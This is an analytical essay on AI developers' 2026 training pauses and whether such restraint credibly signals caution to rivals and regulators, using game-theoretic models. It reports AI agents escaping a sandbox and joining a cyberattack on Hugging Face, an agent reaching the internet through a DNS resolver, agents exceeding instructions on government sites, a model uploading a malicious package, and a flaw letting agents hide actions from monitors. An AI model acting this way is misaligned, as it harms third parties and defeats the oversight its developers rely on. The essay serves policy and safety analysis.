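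## Training pauses and staff moved to safety work in 2026

Customers can notice when a company withholds a model but not when it starts a training run late, so outsiders know about the 2026 pauses mainly from the companies' own announcements. Some of these came weeks later, and press reports differ on what stopped, when and why.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped in July from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models. Hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down.

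OpenAI explained its response on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which jobs could resume. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

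Reports such as Heath's that OpenAI had paused frontier training were therefore only partly right. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Kahn dates the two-week pause to late July, so it was over before OpenAI announced it. However, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18.

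OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, a threshold in the company's safety framework. The attack probably explains the two-week pause, because OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra might be Critical until August 7, at least a week into the pause. The finding about Astra explains more of what followed, when OpenAI began to monitor every use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra jobs paused until they could meet stricter security rules.

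OpenAI's detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring is the only part of the response for which OpenAI published a computing overhead. It estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference it monitors, where inference is the computation needed to run a model. If monitored work made up 30% of the company's computing, for example, the overhead would be 6% of the total.

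OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no amount. Experts told Fortune that investigating the hack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That estimate excludes the delayed research, which may well have cost more.

The new controls failed within five weeks. On September 20 an agent that was supposed to have no internet access discovered that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI published a report on the escape on September 25 and announced a second pause. Micah Carroll, a preparedness lead at the company, wrote that all inference for its most capable models remained stopped, so this pause went further than the two-week pause in reinforcement learning.

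In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) links the second pause to a different disclosure, made the same day, about agents that had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. The September escape is a better explanation, because OpenAI made the restart conditional in its technical report on closing the gap that the agent had used, and cited the escape again when it announced the restart.

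Reports give different dates for the escape. An early version of a Reuters story, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives September 2. Kahn, writing on September 26, gives September 20 and places the escape on the previous weekend. September 2 is probably a typing error, since it was a Wednesday and September 20 was a Sunday. A longer version of the Reuters story, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), gives only the month.

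The date of the escape limits how long the pause could have been. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. Carroll's wording suggests the pause had already begun by September 25, so it lasted between 6 and 11 days. If the escape had happened on September 2, the pause could have lasted four weeks.

OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed. In September it had said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Anyone relying on that statement in mid-October would have thought training was still paused.

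On September 28 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, a third decision that is easy to confuse with the pauses. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls this a delay, whereas *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company scrapped a release planned for October. The descriptions are compatible if OpenAI dropped this version but meant to release a corrected one later. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior.

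### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Rojas notes that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it judges its progress on safety and security unsatisfactory by January.

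In the months before November 30, Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On that date it was still moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. A shorter wait is defensible for a company acting alone, because it falls behind by the full length of the wait, whereas if every company waits 90 days, none falls behind the others. A careful developer could therefore accept two weeks alone and sincerely support three months for all, but a careless one could take the same position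 if it expected the law to fail.

How much the 14-day rule delays Anthropic depends on what it did before. The delay is almost two weeks per model if its researchers used to put a new model to work on the next one within a day, but there is no delay if they already spent two weeks testing it first.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Trigger | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks from late July | Attack on Hugging Face | August 18, after it had ended |
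| OpenAI, September | Training of, and all inference for, its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, until October 1 | Sandbox escape on September 20 | Start announced September 25, end announced October 23 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | None, according to Amodei | November 30 |

### Forced pauses and chosen ones

A company whose agents have just attacked another firm has many reasons other than caution to stop training. It has to find the flaw that allowed the attack, prevent an immediate repeat and be able to tell officials that it responded. If 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would pause after such an incident, the pause should raise an observer's probability that the developer is careful from 50% to only about 54%. The incident may already have lowered that probability, since careless developers presumably have more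 incidents.

The steps that went beyond containment are better evidence about OpenAI's caution. It kept its largest run on hold after the two weeks ended, and it extended monitoring to work it had previously considered less risky. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. But a careless company might have done some of this too. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been commercially reckless. The decision to withhold the model also became public the day before AI executives were due at the White House.

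OpenAI may have been sincere about the August controls even though they failed in September, because a careful developer can still be bad at security. During the second pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. A company that only wanted to appear cautious might have skipped this exercise, but a company that feared another scandal would have run it too.

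Amodei, by contrast, describes Anthropic's delay as proactive. He writes that no safety or security incident caused it, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. A careless company would be less likely to stop training in those circumstances, so the delay should be stronger evidence of caution than OpenAI's pauses. But a company that isn't dealing with an emergency can choose when to stop, and it may choose the weeks when stopping is least disruptive, so a skeptic should look at the timing of Anthropic's delay. OpenAI's pauses are easy to explain without assuming any caution, but it can hardly have timed them for convenience, since it did not choose the day its agents attacked Hugging Face.

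A proactive delay can still be a response to pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. By the end of November, Nolan reports, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters. Anthropic had also had incidents of its own, including one Gangwar mentions in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real public library of Python software. Amodei's denial is about what caused the delay, and it is compatible with both the incidents and the criticism.

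Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he writes, circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. If circumstances forced the November delay, a careless company in Anthropic's position would have delayed too.

### What six weeks cost

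Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is between about a ninth and a quarter of that.

These fractions assume that competitors kept going at full speed. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic gave up the lead it would have gained from OpenAI's delay, and its position relative to OpenAI was roughly what it would have been if neither had lost time. Giving up that lead was still a sacrifice, but a much easier one to accept than falling six weeks behind.

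The pause also costs Anthropic no sales until the next generation of models reaches customers later than it otherwise would have, and the company may make up some of the time in later stages of training. The staff transfers slow its capability work sooner. They are also harder to explain as a convenient use of a quiet period, because people who work on reinforcement learning and inference have plenty to do between pretraining runs. But Anthropic can move the staff back, and even a careless company would want some of their new work done, such as protecting model weights from theft.

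When the market opened on November 30, investors had their first chance to react, and Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7%. Months earlier, the LessWrong scenario *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm* had described a pause that cost the company perhaps $2 billion of its valuation per day. That imagined pause was much more alarming than the real one, because Anthropic's safety researchers had discovered that its main arguments for the safety of its models had failed, and the company had to hold back one model and stop training another. Investors in the scenario learned that Anthropic's product might be dangerous, whereas in November they learned that the company wanted more time before starting on a new model.

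The rise has at least three possible explanations. Investors may have thought that the delay cost very little. They may have expected it to cost something but valued the trust it would earn from groups such as regulators or large customers. Or the price may have risen for reasons other than the delay. Nolan reports that rumors had spread over the preceding weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown, but investors could have taken them as a sign of a very capable model. Amodei's essay also contained a detailed plan for legislation, which investors may have thought would suit Anthropic better than its competitors.

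The explanations have different implications for whether the delay works as a signal. In the running example, a four-week delay costs either developer 400 in lost profit and brings it trust worth 360, leaving the company 40 poorer. The careful developer still delays because it values the harm avoided at 240. The careless one values it at only 40, so it gains nothing by copying. If a delay fully separates the two types, then, shareholders who care only about profit should value the company slightly less afterward. If they value it more because the trust is worth more than the lost profit, a company that cared only about profit would also have delayed, provided it foresaw their reaction. The same is true if they think the delay costs nothing.

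A rise caused by the delay itself would make the delay weaker evidence of caution, at least if a careless company would have lost as much profit and gained as much trust by delaying. It would not show that Anthropic was insincere, because a careful company can do something for good reasons and also benefit from it.

One day's price can't establish whether the delay caused the rise. The change combines the profit that investors expected Anthropic to lose, the value they put on the added trust, and the effect of all other news. A 7% rise could be a gain of 8 points from trust less 1 for lost profit, or a gain of 10 from the encryption rumors less 3 for a delay that investors disliked. To separate these effects, financial economists usually start by using months of earlier prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, but Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two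 weeks. The 7% is also the rise at the market's opening, when traders had barely had time to read an essay of more than 4,000 words. If Anthropic extends the delay in January, on a day without other important news, the price reaction will be easier to interpret.

### Was there a run to delay?

Developers don't pretrain new models continuously. After a run ends, they may need the same computers for later stages of training, or time to prepare data for the next run. The commenter who suspected safety-washing worried that Anthropic had relabeled such a gap as a pause.

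A gap might also account for only part of the delay. If four of the six weeks would have passed without pretraining anyway, a careless developer would give up only two weeks of pretraining, at a net cost of 180 in the running example, to win a prize worth 360. The announced delay would have to last at least eight weeks to be convincing, because the first four would cost the developer nothing.

Amodei says Anthropic had intended to start in November. If that were false, the people responsible for pretraining would know, so another commenter expected a whistleblower to expose any sham. A third, Afterimage, argued that a mostly fake pause would waste the company's credibility for very little gain, unless superintelligence were only months away. These are good reasons to doubt an outright lie, but weaker reasons to doubt that the account is a flattering version of the truth. The November date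 might have been real but optimistic, with everyone on the project privately expecting it to slip. In that case nobody would have lied, and an employee who knew the whole story might see nothing worth reporting.

An outsider can allow for this possibility without knowing whether it is true. They might start with a 50% probability that the developer is careful, and expect a careful developer to announce a delay like this one with probability 0.6 and a careless one with probability 0.3, mostly when it has a gap to fill. By Bayes's rule, the announcement would then raise the probability that the developer is careful to 2/3.

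Suppose an independent evaluator checks the delay, and would confirm it as a real sacrifice with probability 0.9 if the developer is careful and 0.3 if it is careless. Before the check, the odds that the developer is careful are 2 to 1. Confirmation is three times as likely for a careful developer, so it raises the odds to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

An evaluator would fail to confirm the delay with probability 0.1 for the careful developer and 0.7 for the careless one, so a failed check would lower the probability that the developer is careful from 2/3 to 2/9, or about 22%. A developer that announced a delay and then failed the check would be worse off than if it had never attracted attention. Careless developers therefore have a reason to avoid evaluators, and a developer's willingness to admit them is some evidence of caution.

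The second step works only if the confirmation adds new information. Ortutay, Nolan, Rojas and Gangwar all reported Anthropic's delay, but all four relayed Amodei's essay, so reading all four reports should not make anyone more confident than reading one. Confirmation from an evaluator who depends on the developer's goodwill adds some information, but less than confirmation from an independent evaluator. If such an evaluator would confirm a careless developer's delay with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, confirmation would raise the probability from 2/3 to only 75%.

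### What an evaluator would have to see

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company and report on its safety practices. Amodei wants them to have "employee-like access". To confirm that a pretraining delay was a real sacrifice, they would need several kinds of records, including some that many employees never see.

The first are records of what the company's computers were doing. A large pretraining run occupies many chips for weeks, so an evaluator who could read the job records for every data center would probably notice one that had started in secret. The evaluator could also see what the chips were used for during the pause. Whatever its reasons for waiting, the company gave up much more if the chips stood idle or ran safety experiments than if it used the six weeks to improve its next commercial release.

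Computer records alone can't show whether a company delayed a November run or never planned one. An evaluator also needs schedules written before the decision to delay, and evidence that the plan was serious, such as chips reserved for November and training data ready to use. The intervals between earlier runs would help too. If Anthropic normally waited two months between runs, a two-month wait this time would be unremarkable.

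An evaluator would need to check staff lists more than once, for both the teams people joined and the teams they left. A company that moved 100 engineers to safety and then hired 100 to replace them would have increased its safety work without slowing its capability work. For the 14-day wait, the useful evidence is the date each new model first helped develop another.

All of this information is commercially sensitive. Competitors would like to see Anthropic's training schedule, for example, so an evaluator might be allowed to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it. Outsiders would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is still an improvement if the evaluator has other clients, a reputation to lose and no shares in the company.

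The evaluators' access is at an early stage. Amodei writes that Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. How much they can verify depends on which employees' level of access they get. A senior manager in pretraining would know whether the November date was firm, but a newly hired safety researcher might not.

Two AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, carried out a pilot review of an internal OpenAI system earlier in 2026. In October, according to Reuters, they published several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Such embarrassing findings suggest that the reviewers had meaningful access and some freedom to publish. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their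 review also covered the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, not whether a training run stopped.

Outside experts asked for something similar after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight and a way to determine how the company had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also approved, but pointed out that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether even a careless company would have withheld the model.

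Evaluators would also need to be able to report promptly. An evaluator at OpenAI on October 1 who was free to publish a single sentence could have told outsiders, three weeks before the company did, that training had restarted.

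## What rivals conclude

A rival that learns of a competitor's pause has to decide whether to slow down too or use the time to catch up. Even if it knows the pause is real, it must also predict what the competitor will do next. Political scientists call a similar problem the security dilemma, in which two states that only want to be safe arm against each other because neither can be sure what the other intends.

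Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models how parties can overcome mistrust, and he developed the model in a 2005 book. His central result is that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. One of them makes a concession that an untrustworthy party would lose too much by making, but that a trustworthy one could survive if the other side exploited it. Kydd used the model to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

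### A first step of the right size

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out Kydd's model with simple payoffs, which can be recast for two AI developers. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. A careful developer would most like both to hold back, but a careless one would most like to race while the other holds back. Either type loses the same amount if it holds back and its rival races.

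| Developer's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, holds back | 2 | −1 |
| Careful, races | 1 | 0 |
| Careless, holds back | 1 | −1 |
| Careless, races | 2 | 0 |

If the companies meet only once, a careful developer should hold back only when it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Suppose two careful developers each think the other is 25% likely to be careful. Both would then race, although each would prefer that neither did.

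Kydd adds an earlier round in which each company decides whether to make a smaller concession. Each sees what the other did before facing the main decision. Let *α* be the size of the stakes in the first round relative to the second, and suppose that only careful companies hold back in the first round. If both hold back, they trust each other in the second.

For a careful developer, holding back in the first round yields 0.25 × 2*α* − 0.75 × *α*, or −0.25*α*, while racing yields 0.25*α*. Holding back thus lowers its first-round payoff by 0.5*α*, but gives it a 25% chance of meeting another careful developer and gaining 2 in the second round, an expected gain of 0.5. It will hold back if *α* is at most 1.

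A careless developer would get −0.5*α* by holding back and 0.5*α* by racing, so imitating a careful developer lowers its payoff by *α*. In return, it would get a 25% chance of fooling a careful rival and racing ahead of it in the second round. That chance is worth 0.5, so the careless developer will refuse to imitate if *α* is at least 0.5. The first round therefore separates careful developers from careless ones if it is at least half as large as the second round and no larger than it.

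With these payoffs and a level of trust *t* below 50%, the general condition is

2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

Suppose the main decision is whether to hold back for 20 weeks, and the stakes are proportional to the length of the delay.

| Trust before the first round | First delays that separate the types |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4 to 5 weeks |
| 25% | 10 to 20 weeks |
| 40% | 16 to 80 weeks |

Some first step works however little the companies trust each other, but it must be smaller when trust is lower. A careful developer that distrusts its rivals can't risk much, but a careless one expects few careful rivals to fool, so a small sacrifice is enough to deter it. The range of steps that work also narrows as trust falls. At 10% trust, the companies would have to choose a delay between four and five weeks without knowing the payoffs that determine those limits.

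Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst of each other, argue that concessions are nearly always too dangerous for a well-meaning state or too small to convince anyone. They call this a Goldilocks problem. In Kydd's model, when the first step is too small, careless parties sometimes take it if trust is low and always take it if trust is high, so that they can exploit the other side later. Two companies that get through a two-week joint pause without incident may therefore have learned nothing about what either would do when much more was at stake.

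The model also assumes that a careful developer prefers mutual restraint to winning the race alone. Askell and colleagues (2019), whom Rosenstock cites, argue that if responsible development requires any extra resources, even developers that want good outcomes face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so reassuring a rival would not stop it from racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, because its dangers are so great that each side would rather cooperate if the other did. Companies could be in either situation, depending on how dangerous they think the next model is.

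A developer may also care a great deal about harm and still be a poor partner. If it believes it is the only careful company in the race, it may think the world is safest when it wins and everyone else holds back. Under the payoffs above, it would then behave like the careless type.

### A receiver that gains from the pause

A rival, unlike a regulator, may take customers from a company that pauses. In Qi's model of release timing, if the first company to release gets 60% of the market, a company that lets its rival go first gets 40% instead of the 50% it would have had by releasing on the same day. The rival gains those 10 percentage points.

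A convincing signal can therefore backfire, unlike in the earlier examples, where a reputation for caution always helped. If a careless rival becomes certain that its competitor will hold back, it knows that racing will earn it 2 instead of 0. A careful rival with the same information would hold back too. The company that pauses needs to know something about its rival's type to tell whether being believed will help.

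Rivals may also treat a pause as evidence about the company's technology. They might suspect that a training run failed and speed up while they can still take the lead. Or they might conclude that the company is so far ahead that it can wait without losing its lead. Either could be true even if the company is sincere about its caution.

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining shows how hard it is to distinguish a developer's caution from its ability to absorb a delay. Four days after announcing the postponement, the company published a chart with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. A company with such a model in reserve gives up less by starting the next one late, at least in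 the short run. OpenAI could reasonably conclude both that Anthropic meant what it said about safety and that its unreleased models made the delay easier to bear.

Rivals can also compare a company's appeals for restraint with its product plans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was weighing a launch to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive had called for an industry-wide slowdown. A launch would be compatible with that call, since he had said that pacing did not mean halting progress. But the report gave competitors little reason to believe that Anthropic would give up market share for safety.

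Qi finds that voluntary commitments can sustain a cooperative delay if everyone can observe them and detect violations. Detection has to be quick, because a company that finds out about its rival's continued training only when the finished model goes on sale may be months too late to respond.

### When rivals know too much

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that more information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Their paper *Racing to the Precipice* models teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability. The team with the highest result wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

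In one model, two teams have capabilities equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and each considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, it chooses a level of safety equal to half its capability, so weaker teams take more risk. The average risk of disaster is then 33%.

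If both capabilities are public, the trailing team has nothing to lose and drops all its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader then has to limit its safety level to the size of its lead, up to the maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster. A lead of 1.5 eliminates the risk, but a lead of 1 would too, so large leads don't make up for the close races, and the average risk rises to 42%.

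This result depends on several conditions. If the teams didn't mind who won, they would have no reason to cut safety. The size of the effect also depends on how much capabilities vary. When they range from 0 to 1, the three risks are 50%, 67% and 67%, so learning the rival's capability is no more dangerous than knowing only one's own. The race happens only once, so the teams can't build trust, and they can't agree to slow down.

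Most importantly, the information in this model is about what rivals can do, while Kydd's parties learn what the other side wants. A pause could therefore make both developers safer if a rival learned from it only that its competitor was careful, but it could speed up the race if the rival learned only that the competitor was barely ahead.

### How people read reassurance

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory, giving participants the same incentives as in the two-round game. As the model predicts, well-meaning players were best able to recognize each other when the first round's stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than predicted. Even the most credible signals left players with considerable doubt, and well-meaning pairs often still competed.

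Laboratory players who began with less trust also found it substantially harder to cooperate, although in theory they needed only to start with smaller stakes. A company might therefore fail to persuade a suspicious rival even if it designed its first step perfectly.

Two other studies suggest that the problem lies partly with the receiver. In Quek's earlier experiment, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), sunk costs carried information about resolve but did not sway receivers. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Rathbun, reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals changed minds most among the people who needed reassurance least, and so drove opinions further apart.

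Different starting points alone would not normally widen the disagreement between observers. Suppose one observer thinks a developer is 60% likely to be careful, another thinks 20%, and both agree that a pause is 8/3 times as likely from a careful developer as from a careless one. After a pause, they should move to 80% and 40%, still 40 percentage points apart. If the skeptic dismisses the pause and stays at 20%, the gap grows to 60 points.

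Executives at AI companies know far more about training schedules than survey respondents know about Iran's nuclear program, and they have more reason to get the answer right. They also deal with each other repeatedly. But they have strong prior opinions. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei the "arch nemesis" of OpenAI's chief executive. The phrase is a journalist's embellishment, but if either man thinks of the other in similar terms, the experiments give some reason to expect him to discount good evidence, though they can't show by how much.

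### The argument over perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that AI companies normally keep private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. Its logarithm is called pretraining loss, because it reflects what a model learns in pretraining, before reinforcement learning. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured this loss on its internal source code and that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. If the logarithm is natural, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

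Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, or about two equally likely tokens. He proposed that developers agree on common limits and cross each one only after their ability to monitor and understand AI behavior had reached a specified milestone. He didn't propose a number for the first limit.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Anthropic announced its delay. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every leading company should be willing to make the same commitment. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind, and said that OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much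 smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

A careless company could have written the same post, because it would like its rivals to slow down and loses little by endorsing a limit that nobody has defined. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores on technology companies that say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Rivals could therefore learn more from what OpenAI asks its lobbyists to support than from the post.

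Publishing the perplexity figures was more costly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thanked OpenAI for releasing them at a real cost to itself. But competitors learn the same thing from the figures whether the publisher is careful or careless. If both types of company bear the same cost and gain the same reward, publishing can't show which type a company is.

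The costs would differ between careful and careless developers if publication made binding limits more likely. Suppose publishing the figures costs either type 100 in competitive position, and the better chance of limits is worth 60 to a careful developer but is a loss of 60 to a careless one. The net cost of publishing is then 40 for the careful developer and 160 for the careless one. If the gain in reputation were worth between 40 and 160, only the careful developer would publish, so publication would reveal its type. Both would publish for the full prize of 360 from the running example.

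The figures are also good advertising. They show little improvement in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then a large improvement by GPT-6.2 and a further one in an unreleased model. A company whose pretraining had barely improved recently would have had much more to lose by publishing.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve and described this as responding in kind. The step was easier for Anthropic than for OpenAI because silence was beginning to look bad. Daniel Kokotajlo had already remarked that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic, and Don't Worry About the Vase had called on Anthropic to follow. The reply is therefore weak evidence of caution, but it shows that the two companies can trade similar small concessions within two weeks.

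Neither curve shows who is ahead, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that outsiders can therefore compare only the curves' shapes. This makes the figures less dangerous than the public capabilities in the race model, but also less useful for setting a common limit.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes Kaplan's three objections to basing limits on loss. First, loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit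 on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior.

The second objection matters most for signaling. If a careless developer can get under a limit by making its figures look worse, it gives up almost nothing by promising to respect that limit, so both careful and careless developers would sign.

Anthropic also had a possible commercial reason to object. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity of each token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so a lower limit of 0.68 would stop only the second. A simple limit would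 therefore bind Anthropic sooner, and a careless company in its position would have looked for reasons to reject it. Kaplan's comparisons of OpenAI's own models remain valid regardless of his motives.

He also suggested tracking the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A rival could judge how serious Anthropic is by whether Anthropic accepts limits on these measures that would stop its own next model, not only OpenAI's.

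Based on Kydd's model, a more informative first move might be for OpenAI to set a numerical threshold that its next model is likely to reach, and promise to hold the model back for a few weeks if it does, whether or not anyone else did the same. A careless company would dislike this promise more than a careful one would, provided that it couldn't avoid the delay by adjusting the figures. If Anthropic then made the same promise, each company would have some reason to risk a longer delay.

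Each company would still need to know that the other had kept its word. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. If the same evaluators worked inside both companies, they could tell each whether the other was meeting an agreed standard without revealing how capable its models were. The companies may need the government's help to agree on that standard, since Amodei warns that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult.

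## What regulators conclude

Regulators need to know which companies are careful and how much a rule would cost companies to follow. Companies know these costs better than regulators do, and their voluntary restraint can be evidence of what the costs are. This gives a company two further motives for restraint. It may hope to deter tighter standards, or to encourage standards that hurt its rivals. Innes and Sam (2008) mention both motives in their work on voluntary pollution cuts.

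### Restraint that invites a rule

In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) imagines two firms that can use either a dirty technology or a clean one. Both firms know whether the clean technology is cheap or expensive to run, but the government doesn't. One firm can run it more efficiently than the other. The government wants what is best for society, so it would require the clean technology only if it thought compliance was probably cheap, and at first it is too doubtful to act. The more efficient firm can try to persuade the government by adopting the clean technology before any rule requires it.

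The efficient firm benefits if the rule raises its rival's costs enough. In one of Denicolò's examples, the efficient firm earns the following profits, scaled so that it earns 100 when both firms are dirty.

| Situation | Clean technology is cheap | Clean technology is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm adopts it | 100 | 100 |
| Only the efficient firm adopts it | 100 | 56 |
| A rule makes both adopt it | 156 | 127 |

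The rule cuts the rival's profit from 100 to 25 or 14. The efficient firm gains from the rule in either case, so it would say compliance is cheap whether or not that were true. Early adoption is better evidence. It costs the firm nothing if the technology is cheap, but if the technology is expensive, the firm gives up 44 before the rule to gain 27 after it. A firm with expensive technology therefore profits from adopting early only if the period after the rule counts more than about 1.65 times as much as the period before. When it does, firms with high costs sometimes adopt early too, and the government sometimes imposes a rule that does more harm than good.

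Denicolò's real-world examples are Arco and DuPont. Arco, an oil company, developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked California to base its new standard on that fuel, while the industry association opposed the regulations. The industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened. DuPont broke with other makers of chlorofluorocarbons in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter limits on the chemicals. It held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the limits came.

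Neither firm in the model cares about pollution. A regulator that sees one of them exceed the rules should become more confident that compliance is cheap, but not that the firm is cautious. The same confusion can arise with delays. In the running example, each week of delay costs the careful developer a net 40. The careless developer values the harm avoided at 10, so its net cost would also be 40 if long contracts with customers reduced its lost profit from 100 to 50. Both would then accept the same delays for the same reward, and a regulator could not tell from the delays which one was careful.

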